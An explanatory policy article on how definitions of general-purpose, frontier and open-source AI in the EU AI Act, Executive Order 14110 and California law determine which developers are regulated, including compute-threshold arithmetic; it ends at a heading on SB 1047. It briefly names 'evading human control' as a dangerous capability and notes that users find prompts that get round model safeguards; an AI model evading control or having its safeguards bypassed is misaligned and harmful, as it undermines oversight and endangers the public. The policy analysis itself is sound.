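# How changing definitions of open-source, frontier and general AI decide who is regulated

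## How a definition decides who is regulated

Laws on artificial intelligence (AI) seldom apply to all AI. Legislators define a category, such as the "general-purpose AI model", the "frontier model" or the "free and open-source" model, and attach duties or exemptions to it. The duties include publishing documentation, testing for dangerous abilities and reporting serious incidents. The wording of the definition determines which developers have these duties. Companies also use such categories in contracts, where the term "artificial general intelligence" can determine who holds which rights. Since 2021, legislators, regulators and companies in the European Union (EU) and the United States have repeatedly changed these definitions, bringing some developers into a category and removing others.

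A scope definition determines which models, companies or activities a law's duties apply to. *Defining the scope of AI regulations* (Schuett, 2019) identifies four parts of scope: what the law regulates, whom, where and from when. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how the EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, defines all four in its chapter on general-purpose models. The chapter covers models that can competently perform a wide range of tasks. Its duties fall on the "provider", meaning whoever brings such a model to market under its own name, including providers based outside the Union. The chapter has applied since 2 August 2025.

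The duties are set out elsewhere in the text and refer to the category only by name. Changing the definition therefore changes who must comply with every duty, even though the wording of the duties stays the same.

### Two ways to get the line wrong

A definition is over-inclusive if it covers cases that do not need regulation, given the law's purpose, and under-inclusive if it misses cases that do. Schuett illustrates both problems with older definitions of AI as a system able to achieve goals in the world. A law using such a definition would cover a program that plays games. It would not cover a self-driving car that could kill someone because it cannot reliably recognise pedestrians, since the car fails to achieve its goal.

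In *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, a 2026 commentary for the Center for Data Innovation, Maldonado calls over-inclusion a "compliance tax", with developers paying for audits, risk frameworks and reports on models that pose nothing like a catastrophic risk. Under-inclusion leaves out the systems that the law exists to regulate. Moving a numerical threshold to reduce one error usually increases the other. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, observe that a low threshold may cover too much and a high one too little. But as the self-driving car example shows, a badly chosen criterion can produce both errors at once, and then changing the number doesn't help.

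Developers also need to know whether a definition covers them. The Institute for Law & AI's *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* says that when they can't tell, cautious companies follow rules that do not bind them, others break the law by accident, and more disputes end up in court. Schuett wants legal definitions to be precise and also flexible enough to survive technical progress. These aims conflict because a precise numerical threshold soon becomes outdated, while a phrase that stays current, such as "the most advanced models", leaves developers unsure whether they are covered.

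### Weights, foundation models and FLOP

A modern AI model is a neural network, a mathematical structure whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers called weights. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes them as the strength of the connections between the network's nodes. During training, a developer repeatedly runs data through the network and adjusts the weights to improve the outputs. Anyone with the weights and enough hardware can run the model, so a developer that lets the public download them gives up most of its control over who uses it. A model whose weights the public can download is called open-weight, whatever its licence.

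A foundation model is a model trained on broad data that can be adapted to many different tasks. The *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) takes this definition from Bommasani and colleagues and applies it to both terms in its title. The EU's category is slightly narrower because it excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, while the profile includes research models. A university laboratory can therefore have a foundation model used only for research and have no obligations under the EU's rules.

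Regulators measure the arithmetic used to train a model in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is a single calculation, such as an addition or a multiplication. Training compute is the total number of these operations over the whole of training, not the number performed per second. Heim and Koessler note that an Nvidia A100, a chip that many developers have used for training, can perform 312 trillion operations a second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 in a week. At that rate, a single chip would need about a thousand years to perform 10^25 operations.

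For a dense model, meaning one that uses all its parameters on every piece of text, two published figures are enough for an estimate:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

C is the training compute, P is the number of parameters (in practice, the weights) and D is the number of training tokens, which are short pieces of text, often a word or part of a word. The six is the approximate number of operations each parameter takes part in for each token. About two of these, one multiplication and one addition, happen when the model makes its prediction, and about four more happen when the training program works out the correction.

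Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024, makes a good example because its figures are public. In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta describes a dense model with 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion training tokens:

6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

Meta reports the same total. It is almost four times the 10^25 threshold above which the EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk and puts it in a stricter class, but a little over a third of the 10^26 that American state laws require of a frontier model.

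The result does not depend on a precise estimate. The European Commission accepts any method that the provider believes is accurate to within 30%, and an error of that size would put Llama between 2.7 × 10^25 and 4.9 × 10^25, on the same side of both thresholds. Meta's figure covers only pre-training, the main training run. According to Heim and Koessler, later fine-tuning usually added around 1% at the time.

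Mixture-of-experts models complicate the formula because they send each token through only some of their parameters. *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on training data, follows the usual practice of counting only the parameters active for each token. By that count, training a model with a trillion parameters, 50 billion of them active at a time, on as many tokens as Llama would take about 4.7 × 10^24 FLOP. The model would fall below both thresholds despite having more than twice as many parameters as Llama. Developers can instead calculate compute from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by the time they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed actually used.

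### Five kinds of criterion

Heim and Koessler favour training compute as a first filter. The simplest example is a rule that covers every model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. Developers can calculate the figure before training starts, outsiders such as cloud companies can check it, and because compute costs money, the threshold mostly exempts small firms. However, *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) points out that capability is already an imperfect guide to risk, and compute is a less direct one. Heim and Koessler accept this. They would use a compute threshold to decide who must notify a regulator and test a model, and use the test results to decide which precautions follow.

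A law can instead use measured capability to define which models it regulates. The main definition in Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in October 2023, covered models that perform well at dangerous tasks, for instance by making it substantially easier for non-experts to produce a biological weapon. This kind of criterion still works when developers learn to achieve the same capability with less compute. But nobody can measure a model's capabilities until it has been trained, so the rule applies too late to govern the training itself. Good tests of broad capability are also notoriously hard to design, according to *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*.

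Company size is easier to check. California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), imposes its heaviest duties only on frontier developers with annual gross revenue above $500 million. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) would go further and regulate large developers rather than models, as American law has long done in insurance and financial services, where risky products also change fast. The objection is that revenue is a poor guide to the risk of any particular model. California's legislators acknowledged in the law's findings that models from smaller companies may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future.

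The AI Act exempts providers from certain documentation duties if they release a model under a free and open-source licence, unless the model poses systemic risk. Providers of two equally capable models can therefore have different duties because their licences differ. Who qualifies for the exemption depends largely on whose definition of open source applies, and Meta's licence for Llama is one of the disputed cases.

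The last kind of criterion is use. The AI Act bans systems that exploit the vulnerabilities of elderly or disabled people, however little compute went into them. Maldonado distinguishes such rules from frontier laws because they regulate how people use a system, not how a developer builds it. Use works well as a criterion for products with a known purpose, but badly for general-purpose models. The Commission found it infeasible even to list the tasks such a model must be able to perform.

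Most laws combine criteria, and whether a developer or model must meet all of them or only one matters as much as the numbers. SB 53 reserves its heavier duties for developers that exceed both 10^26 operations of training compute and $500 million in revenue. Meta's revenue is far above that line, yet a company of that size whose largest model used as much compute as Llama 3.1 405B would have no duties as a frontier developer, because it would fail the compute test. A company that passed the compute test but had less revenue would only have to meet the lighter duties, such as publishing a basic transparency report. In the EU, a model enters the stricter class either because its capabilities are advanced enough, which the law presumes above a compute threshold, or because the Commission designates it.

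### General-purpose AI is not AGI

"General-purpose AI" refers to the breadth of what a system can do, while "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) also requires a demanding level of ability across that breadth. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses "general-purpose AI" for models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks across different contexts. AGI usually means a system with roughly the full range of human cognitive abilities, although companies define it differently and some contracts set their own test.

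The threshold for a general-purpose AI model is low. The Commission's working test starts at 10^23 FLOP, roughly the compute developers use to train a model with one billion parameters. Training Llama 3.1 405B took about 380 times as much. The model must also be able to do a broad range of tasks, so one that can only transcribe speech falls outside the category even at 10^24 FLOP. A company can owe every duty the AI Act places on general-purpose models without anyone thinking it has built AGI. Meta's paper on Llama, for example, presents the models as existing foundation models and AGI as something still to be developed.

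### Fixed lines, presumptions and movable lines

California sets a fixed threshold of 10^26 operations, and a developer whose foundation model exceeds it cannot avoid the category by showing that the model is harmless. The state's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, but only the legislature can enact them.

The EU's AI Act uses a rebuttable presumption, which is a default that a developer can contest. The law presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high impact capabilities", according to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, which gives the text as of 27 July 2026. The provider must notify the Commission but may argue that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk, and it bears the burden of proof (European Commission, *Article 52*). For example, a developer that trained a new model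 in December 2026 with as much compute as Llama 3.1 405B would have to notify the Commission, but could then present test scores to show that the model falls well short of the leading ones. California's law does not allow that argument. The Commission can also designate a model below 10^25 FLOP if it finds the capabilities or impact equivalent.

An agency may also have the power to change a regulatory threshold. Article 51 directs the Commission to amend the EU's rebuttable 10^25 threshold by delegated act when necessary to keep up with better algorithms and hardware.

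A fixed technical threshold can become outdated as computers improve. In the 1990s, American export controls defined a supercomputer by how many operations it could perform per second. Ordinary commercial machines soon passed the threshold, the Clinton administration had to revise it repeatedly, and the measure eventually became useless, as *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* recounts. Agencies can usually act faster than legislatures and often know the subject better. But an American agency that has to invite public comment can take several months to several years to make a new rule, and a court can strike down an agency's definition on grounds that would not apply to a statute.

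### Gain and intent

Any threshold benefits someone. A company with revenue just under $500 million benefits from California's revenue threshold, and a rich company benefits from a compute threshold set above what was used to train its largest model. Benefiting from a threshold doesn't prove that a company sought it. Legislators can have their own reasons, such as avoiding burdens on smaller companies behind the frontier, which SB 53's findings cite.

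Public support for a bill is also weak evidence that a company sought a particular definition. The California State Assembly's analysis of SB 53 lists Anthropic, a frontier developer, among the supporters, and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress among the opponents. A company may back a law because it agrees with it or because the law will burden its rivals more, and the listing doesn't show which. The listed positions may also be out of date, since the Assembly's analysts warned that some groups might not have had time to update them after late amendments. Showing that a company sought a particular definition requires more direct evidence, such as a letter or proposed amendment in which the company asks for that wording.

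## How the EU came to regulate general-purpose models, 2021 to 2024

The AI Act, as the European Commission proposed it in April 2021, regulated uses of AI and had no category for general-purpose models. It banned some uses as unacceptable and allowed a wide range of "high-risk" ones on conditions, according to the EU Legislation in Progress briefing *Artificial intelligence act*. Software that ranks job applicants, for instance, was high-risk, so its provider would have to test and document it.

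This approach relied on each system having an "intended purpose". The law still uses the term, which the European Commission's *Article 3* page defines as the use that the provider specifies in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation. A language model has no single intended use. GPT-3, which OpenAI had offered access to since 2020, could write advertisements, summarise contracts or comment on a CV. A recruitment firm that built a screening tool on GPT-3 would plainly have had the duties of a high-risk provider, but it was unclear whether OpenAI would have had any duties.

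### From "general purpose AI system" to "foundation model"

The Council of the EU, where national governments negotiate legislation, first proposed no requirements for developers such as OpenAI. Slovenia, which chaired the Council in late 2021, drafted a partial rewrite of the bill, the *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021). Under its new Article 52a, a "general purpose AI system" had no intended purpose, and selling one triggered no requirements. Anyone who built such a system into a regulated product became that product's provider, even if they had not modified the system. The original developer was only expected to cooperate "as appropriate". A recruitment firm that built such a system into a regulated product would therefore have had to answer for a model it had not trained and could not inspect.

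France took over the Council presidency in January 2022 and changed direction. Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, French EU Council Presidency defines requirements for general purpose systems* reports that governments discussed a new French text on 17 May. The text defined general-purpose systems by tasks such as image and speech recognition, and it included them even when they were released as open-source software.

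The large American developers preferred something closer to the Slovenian version. TIME magazine reported in June 2023, citing documents released under freedom-of-information rules, that OpenAI had sent EU officials a paper on the bill in September 2022. OpenAI argued that GPT-3 was not a high-risk system by itself, although customers could put it to high-risk uses. According to TIME, Microsoft and Google had also argued that the strictest duties should fall on the companies that chose such uses. BusinessEurope (2022), the European employers' federation, took a similar position in a statement on 30 November 2022, the day OpenAI released ChatGPT. It objected that broad regulation of general-purpose systems went against the logic of the Act's risk-based approach.

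The argument has some force, because the same model can be harmless in a spelling checker and dangerous in a hospital, and only the company building the product knows how it will be used. But that company often can't correct a fault that comes from the model's training. If GPT-3 had learned to rate women's CVs lower, the recruitment firm could have detected the bias and perhaps worked around it, but only OpenAI could have retrained the model.

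The Council settled its position on 6 December 2022. According to its press release, reproduced in the European Commission's *Council of EU*, some of the high-risk requirements would apply to general-purpose systems that could become part of high-risk ones, but only after the Commission specified how in an implementing act, a type of secondary legislation. A developer like OpenAI was therefore potentially covered but didn't yet know what it would have to do. Article 4c of the Council's text also let a provider avoid these duties by excluding all high-risk uses in its instructions, provided it did so in good faith.

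The European Parliament was still working on its own version when ChatGPT became popular. It adopted its position on 14 June 2023 by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to GALA (2023), an association of advertising lawyers. Its version regulated the model itself, before anyone built it into a product. It defined a foundation model as one "trained on broad data at scale", designed for generality of output and adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks, as quoted in Inside Privacy's *EU Parliament's AI Act Proposals Introduce New Obligations for Foundation Models*. This definition is close to the academic one and has no minimum size, compute threshold or reference to intended purpose.

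Sidley's *European Parliament Adopts AI Act Compromise Text Covering Foundation and Generative AI* (2023) explains that a new Article 28b placed the duties on providers of foundation models, not on their users, and added further duties for generative AI. Providers would have had to identify and reduce foreseeable risks, control the quality of their training data and register their models in an EU database. The article expressly included models released under free and open-source licences, so a start-up giving away a small model would have had the same basic duties as OpenAI.

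Fieldfisher's *The proposed regulation of AI foundation models and generative purpose AI*, a law firm's commentary on the May 2023 committee draft, judged that GPT-3 and Google's PaLM 2 would probably have had to leave the market immediately if the text had been in force. Providers would have had time to adapt before the law applied, but the prediction gives an idea of how much the Parliament was asking of every developer in the category.

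### The dispute of November 2023

The Parliament and the Council had to agree on one text, so their negotiators met with the Commission in meetings known as trilogues. By late October 2023 they were converging on a tiered approach, with light duties for all foundation models and heavier ones for the most capable. France, Germany and Italy then objected to binding rules on foundation models of any size.

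That November, Reuters obtained a joint paper in which the three governments proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". Developers would publish model cards, short documents describing what a model can do and where it fails, and there would be no sanctions at first. The governments argued that the risks lie in how people apply AI systems rather than in the technology itself. The 2021 proposal had followed the same logic.

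Two of the few European companies training large language models were Mistral AI, founded in France that spring, and Aleph Alpha, in Germany. Euractiv, a news outlet that covers Brussels, reported that both had pressed their governments to resist. Cédric O, a former French digital minister who had become a shareholder in Mistral and an adviser to it, warned that the Act could kill the company. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, argued publicly that the Act had begun as a product safety law and should remain one. He compared models to programming languages, which people can use to build almost anything, and wanted the duties to fall on whoever builds the product. Aleph Alpha's chief executive, Jonas Andrulis, also wanted the law to regulate uses instead of the underlying technology.

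The companies and the governments plainly wanted the same thing, and the reporting shows that they were in contact, but not that the companies supplied the position. All three governments were anxious about Europe falling behind the United States, and Italy took this position without a developer of comparable prominence to protect. The case for OpenAI's influence in 2022 is stronger in one respect, because the company put its request for a narrower scope in a paper. But the paper doesn't show whether officials would have written a different law without it.

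### A tenfold change in the last days

Spain, which chaired the Council in the second half of 2023, sent governments a compromise on 28 November. That draft, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (Council of the EU, 2023), replaced the Parliament's term "foundation model" with "general-purpose AI model". Systems built on such models remained a separate category, "general-purpose AI systems", with their own duties. Spain kept the Parliament's idea of regulating models directly, described the duties as "very limited", and let developers show compliance by following codes of practice. It also asked governments whether they could accept an exemption for open-source models without systemic risk.

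Under the draft, a model would enter the stricter class, "with systemic risk", in any of three ways. The draft presumed that a model had high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10^26 FLOP of compute, and that it had a significant effect on the market if it had at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. The AI Office, a new body within the Commission, could also decide that a model meeting neither threshold was equivalent.

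No model on the market in late 2023 is known to have used 10^26 FLOP in training. The research institute Epoch AI has estimated that GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, used about 2 × 10^25. Under the Spanish draft, popularity would therefore have decided at first which models were in the stricter class. GPT-4 would very likely have qualified through its number of business customers. A much smaller model from Mistral or Aleph Alpha could have qualified the same way if enough European companies had signed up for it.

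The deal negotiators reached on 9 December, eleven days after the Spanish note, reversed this arrangement. They lowered the compute threshold from 10^26, which would have captured no models, to 10^25, which a handful of developers could already reach. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) states that the threshold was meant to capture the most advanced models. Having 10,000 business users no longer put a model in the stricter class, and became one item on a list for the Commission to consider.

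The lower threshold covered models that the November threshold would have left out. These include Llama 3.1 405B, trained with 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, and Mistral's Large 2, released in July 2024, which Epoch AI estimates to have passed 10^25, according to Lexis+. Large 2 has 123 billion parameters, so by the formula C ≈ 6 × P × D it would have needed about 135 trillion training tokens to reach 10^26, nearly nine times as many as Llama used. Mistral had gained a light regime for its small models, but within eight months of the deal it had apparently trained a model that fell under the strict regime.

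The Spanish draft had required every provider of a general-purpose model to evaluate it using standard methods, but the final text requires this only for models with systemic risk. Parliament formally approved the Act on 13 March 2024 and the Council on 21 May, according to europeansources.info, and it entered into force on 1 August.

### What makes a model general-purpose

Article 3(63) of the final Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that displays "significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into a variety of other systems or applications, regardless of how the provider releases it. The negotiators added the generality requirement after the November draft, which had required only the range of tasks and the potential for integration.

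None of these terms has a numerical threshold. Recital 98 comes closest to providing one. Recitals are explanatory paragraphs that precede the articles and guide their interpretation but are not binding. As quoted by the European Commission, recital 98 treats a model as general if it has at least a billion parameters and learned from a large amount of data "using self-supervision at scale". Self-supervision means the model learns by predicting parts of its own training data, such as the next word in a text, so people don't need to label examples by hand. Mistral's first model, released in September 2023, had about seven billion parameters and easily qualified. The Commission did not introduce its working test of 10^23 FLOP until July 2025.

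The Act separates a model from a system. GPT-4 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines a model with an interface and other software. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 97* gives legal certainty as the reason for the distinction. The distinction also settles the question that the 2021 proposal left open. OpenAI has duties for its model as soon as it supplies the model commercially in the EU, whatever customers then do with it, and the recruitment firm has separate duties for its screening tool. Companies that supply a model free of charge are also in scope, because the Act's definition of a provider includes them.

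### The stricter class

A model belongs to the stricter class if it has "high-impact capabilities", which Article 3(64) defines as capabilities that match or exceed those "recorded in the most advanced general-purpose AI models". This standard is relative, so a model that matched the most advanced models of August 2024 would fall far short of those of December 2026, and would no longer meet the definition if it were compared with them.

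The relative definition tends to let older models out as better ones appear, but the 10^25 presumption in Article 51 keeps them in because their past training compute does not fall. As hardware becomes cheaper, more developers cross the threshold, including some whose models are nowhere near the best. The drafters anticipated some of this. According to the European Commission's *Recital 111*, compute was one of the relevant approximations for capability when the Act entered into force, and the threshold should change over time. Researchers have since criticised compute more sharply as a measure.

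According to the recital, cumulative compute includes pre-training, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data (training material that another model produces) when they are done to improve the model before release. A developer that trained a model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP and used another 3 × 10^24 to generate data for it would exceed the threshold, although the main training run alone would not.

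The Article 52 procedure starts with the provider, which must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition or learning that it will. A provider can know this well before training ends, since developers reserve computing capacity in advance and, as Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112* points out, planning a training run takes considerable work. For example, a company that books enough chips for 3 × 10^25 FLOP in January can't wait until the model is finished in June to notify the Commission.

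A provider that wants to rebut the presumption sends its arguments with the notification, and the model stays in the class if the European Commission finds them insufficient. The Commission must also publish a list of the models in the class, while protecting trade secrets.

To designate a model that the compute threshold misses, the Commission can act on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel of independent experts. The copy of Annex XIII on artificialintelligenceact.eu sets out seven criteria to consider:

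- the number of parameters
- the quality or size of the training data
- training compute, or proxies such as cost, time and energy
- the types of input and output, for example text, images or biological sequences
- benchmark results, including autonomy and the tools the model can use
- reach in the EU market, which the annex presumes to be high at 10,000 registered business users
- the number of registered end-users

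The Commission could therefore add a biology model trained with 5 × 10^24 FLOP to the class if the model is also general-purpose and the Commission finds its abilities equivalent. The provider could ask for a reassessment after six months, but only with detailed reasons that have arisen since the decision.

Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk have four further duties under Article 55. They must evaluate the model, including by deliberately trying to make it misbehave; assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents; and protect the model and its hardware against cyberattack.

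Spain wanted changes to the threshold to go through implementing acts, which involve national governments more closely because a committee of their representatives votes on the Commission's draft. The final text instead uses delegated acts, which the Commission adopts itself and which either the Parliament or the Council can block. By July 2026 the Commission had not used a delegated act to change the threshold. That month, the European Parliament and Council of the EU amended the law through the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which revised the definition of a "safety component" because the old wording risked making too many systems high-risk. The European Commission's updated text of Article 51 confirms that they left the threshold at 10^25.

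The effect of having two classes is clearest for GPT-3, which Fieldfisher had expected the Parliament's version to force off the market. The model has 175 billion parameters, and OpenAI trained it on 300 billion tokens, using about 3.2 × 10^23 FLOP. Under the final Act, it would be a general-purpose model with training compute at roughly a thirtieth of the systemic-risk threshold. Its provider would need documentation, a copyright policy and a summary of the training data.

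### What the open-source exemption lifts

A provider has even fewer of these duties if it releases the model openly. To qualify, according to the European Commission's *Article 53* page, it must use a free and open-source licence that lets people access, use, modify and distribute the model. It must also publish the weights and information on the model's architecture and use, but it need not publish the training data.

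| Duty | For an open-source model without systemic risk |
|---|---|
| Technical documentation for the AI Office and national authorities, Article 53(1)(a) | Lifted by Article 53(2) |
| Information for companies that build the model into their own systems, Article 53(1)(b) | Lifted by Article 53(2) |
| An authorised representative in the EU, for providers based outside it, Article 54 | Lifted by Article 54(6) |
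| A policy to comply with EU copyright law, Article 53(1)(c) | Remains |
| A public summary of the content used for training, Article 53(1)(d) | Remains |
| Cooperation with the Commission and national authorities, Article 53(3) | Remains |

Under Article 54, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the representative is a person or company in the EU that keeps the documentation for ten years and answers to regulators on the provider's behalf. Lifting the duty to appoint one helps American and Chinese developers of open models. Mistral, which is based in Paris, never needed a representative and gains only from the two documentation exemptions.

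Developers of open models must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Recital 104 of the AI Act explains that an open release does not necessarily disclose much about the dataset or about how the developer complied with copyright law. An author who has opted out of text and data mining can't tell from a model's weights whether the developer respected that choice. These may well be the most sensitive duties for companies that trained on material from the web.

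The same recital explains why the exemption ends at systemic risk. Legislators treated openness as a substitute for some of the paperwork, since anyone can examine a published model, but they did not consider transparency and an open licence sufficient reason to excuse a provider from managing systemic risks. Open release can make some risks harder to manage, because a developer can't recall weights that people have already downloaded. Supporters of open models reply that outside researchers find faults faster when they have the weights, but under the Act, a provider of an open model above 10^25 FLOP can regain the exemption only by getting the model out of the systemic-risk class.

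The argument over Meta's licence therefore matters mainly for the smaller Llama models, where the wording of the licence decides whether Meta must provide the documentation. Llama 3.1 405B is above the threshold, so unless Meta rebuts the presumption, the model gets no exemption however open its licence is. Orrick's *The EU AI Act* (2024) notes that the Act does not define "open-source", so the articles do not settle whether the licence qualifies. Recital 102 describes a licence under which users can freely access, use, modify and redistribute the software, data or model. Recital 103 denies the exceptions to components that providers monetise, though posting a model in an open repository does not by itself count as monetising it.

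Finished systems have a separate exemption. Orrick's *The EU AI Act Open Source Exceptions and Considerations* (2024) explains that, under Article 2(12), the Act does not apply to open-source AI systems unless they are high-risk, fall under one of the bans or have transparency duties, as chatbots do. The Act therefore does not cover a volunteer who publishes an open-source spam filter. If the same volunteer publishes an open-source tool for ranking job applicants and supplies it as a product in the EU, the rules from the original 2021 proposal apply, because the tool's intended purpose makes it high-risk.

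## How "frontier" became a legal category in the United States, 2023 to 2024

The EU defined its category by the range of tasks a model can perform, whereas American policymakers began with the danger that a few highly capable models might pose. They took the term "frontier" for these models from AI researchers and companies. The blog Making Science Public (2023) traced the term's history that October. It quotes the AI risk researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who found the first proper definition in a paper from the same year but understood that people had used the term earlier.

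*Frontier AI Regulation*, by Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, appeared in July 2023. Its 24 authors included employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, as well as academics and policy researchers. It defined a frontier AI model as a very capable foundation model that "could possess dangerous capabilities" serious enough to put the public at severe risk. Its examples of such capabilities were helping a non-expert make a biological or chemical weapon, producing highly persuasive personalised disinformation, carrying out unprecedented cyberattacks and evading human control.

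Because of the word "could" in the definition, a model can qualify before anyone has shown that it is dangerous. Anderljung and colleagues thought that the models of 2023 did not yet appear to have dangerous abilities, but that regulators should assume the next generation might. The definition also leaves out narrow models, even dangerous ones. Researchers had already used a drug-discovery system to generate more than 40,000 potentially toxic molecules, including known chemical weapons. Anderljung and colleagues would leave such a system to more targeted laws, partly because it is easier to hold a developer liable for building something dangerous on purpose.

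*Frontier AI Regulation*, a 2023 paper, acknowledged that its definition of frontier AI was too imprecise for a law. Applying it would require someone to judge how likely a model was to be dangerous, and no rigorous method existed for doing that before training. Some of the paper's co-authors preferred to define frontier development as work that aims at new and broad capabilities, for instance by using more training compute than any model already in use. That test is easier to apply, but it would also cover a record-breaking model that turned out to be harmless. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded in 2023, uses a similar definition for its own membership. Its page *Our mission* counts any general-purpose model that outperforms all models that have been widely deployed for at least 12 months, whether or not it is dangerous.

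### The case for acting before release

Many AI laws and proposals at the time regulated particular uses, such as policing. Anderljung and colleagues argued that this would miss some of the most severe risks, because developers cannot fully predict what a model will be able to do or who will use it. Early versions of GPT-3, for example, scored close to zero at arithmetic, and performance jumped at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, according to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*. Some researchers think the scoring produces such jumps, because a model that gets steadily better at individual digits will seem to improve all at once if the test accepts only a fully correct sum. Anderljung and colleagues replied that the fully correct answer is often what matters, and that nobody knows in advance which gradual measure would predict it. The two sides disagree about how early a regulator could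 see a danger coming, but on either view someone still has to test the finished model.

Developers also can't reliably prevent misuse after release, because users keep finding prompts that get round a model's safeguards. Models spread quickly too. In February 2023 Meta let approved researchers download the weights of LLaMA, a language model, and within a week people had posted them on several websites. A regulator that discovered a dangerous ability after such a leak could do little about it. The paper therefore proposed duties that begin during development: safety standards, registration and reports to the government, and possibly a licence to deploy a frontier model or even to develop one.

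An appendix considers how a law could identify these models in advance. One simple option is to cover any foundation model trained with more than, for example, 10^26 FLOP, and to exempt everything below that so small and academic developers would know they had no duties. The appendix estimates that 10^26 FLOP would cost nearly $100 million or more in compute alone. Because better algorithms would eventually let developers build dangerous models below the threshold, it suggests lowering the threshold automatically as models improve on standard tests. Someone could also download an open model trained with just under the threshold and train it further until the total exceeded the limit. A possible remedy is to set minimal requirements for openly releasing models trained with a tenth or a hundredth of the threshold.

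These figures are in the revised version of 7 November 2023. President Biden's executive order had used the same number, 10^26, a week earlier, so the revision is not evidence that the White House took it from the paper. The order gives no reason for choosing that number, and Maldonado, in a commentary for the Center for Data Innovation, finds no strong technical basis for it. It did have practical advantages in 2023, because it was higher than the training compute of any model on the market and only a few companies could afford to reach it.

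### Present harms and incumbents

Critics objected to both the word "frontier" and the policies it stood for. *What term to use for AI in different policy contexts?*, a post on a forum for effective altruists, notes that the word has positive associations with discovery and that industry seems to have converged on it, so people who use it may seem sympathetic to industry. After the British government's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, an opinion piece published by AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, said the policy discussion increasingly resembled "safety washing". It argued that the British and American governments' "frontier model" agenda left existing harms unchecked, and called for firm regulatory limits based on material harm.

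Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI research group fast.ai, was more concerned about who would control the technology. Howard (2023), in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, argued that strict licensing and surveillance of models would probably be ineffective or counterproductive and would concentrate power. A company that already had a licence would have an advantage over a newcomer that needed one.

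Anderljung and colleagues, who thank Howard for his feedback, had anticipated much of this. They wrote that governments should urgently address the risks of current systems and that frontier rules would complement that work. They accepted that licensing could concentrate power in the licensed companies, and wanted governments to be able to stop abuses of market dominance and to support wide access to low-risk AI. They also proposed consulting academics and civil society before implementing anything, to reduce the risk that industry would shape the rules in its own favour.

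The answer on present harms depends on governments also passing other laws, which a paper can recommend but not guarantee. Exempting small models keeps the rules from favouring incumbents over most start-ups, but a start-up that wants to compete at the frontier would still need the same licence as OpenAI. Howard's objection is much weaker against the two American measures that followed, because neither required a licence.

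### Executive Order 14110

President Biden signed the order on 30 October 2023. *Executive Order 14110*, as printed in the Federal Register (2023), uses the term "dual-use foundation model" for a model that has at least tens of billions of parameters, is trained on broad data, is applicable in many contexts, and performs well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security or public health. Its examples are weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and evading human control, which are close to those of Anderljung and colleagues, though the order leaves out disinformation. A developer could not avoid the definition by adding safeguards.

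Biden directed the Secretary of Commerce to require reports from companies that were developing such models or intended to. He did so under the Defense Production Act, which gives the president powers over industry for national defence. The companies had to describe their training plans, who held the model weights, how they protected the weights, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers look for flaws and dangerous behaviour. They did not need permission to train or release a model.

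The Secretary was also to decide which models and computing clusters the reporting duty covered. In the meantime, the order set three interim thresholds:

- more than 10^26 operations of training compute, for models in general
- more than 10^23 operations, for models trained primarily on biological sequence data, such as DNA
- a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations per second, for a cluster of connected machines in a single data centre

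The biological threshold was a thousand times lower than the general one. By the formula C ≈ 6 × P × D, a developer training a model with 10 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens of genetic sequences would use 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP and have to report it. A text model of the same size would need about 1,700 trillion tokens to reach the general threshold. The order could therefore cover the narrow biological models that Anderljung and colleagues had left to other laws. A general chatbot trained on some genomes was still subject to the general threshold of 10^26 FLOP, because biological data would not be its primary training material.

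Owners had to report the location and total computing power of any cluster that reached the cluster threshold, whatever they trained on it. Reaching it would take about 320,000 of the Nvidia A100 chips described earlier, and such a cluster running at full theoretical speed could perform 10^26 operations in less than twelve days. A company that divided the same chips equally between two data centres would not have had to report either cluster.

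According to Maldonado, the first model to cross 10^26 was xAI's Grok 3, in February 2025. President Trump had revoked the order a month earlier, on entering office, as *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* records. The general threshold therefore applied only to planned or ongoing training, never to a released model. Its main lasting effect was to give state legislators a number to copy.

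### SB 1047 and its two conditions

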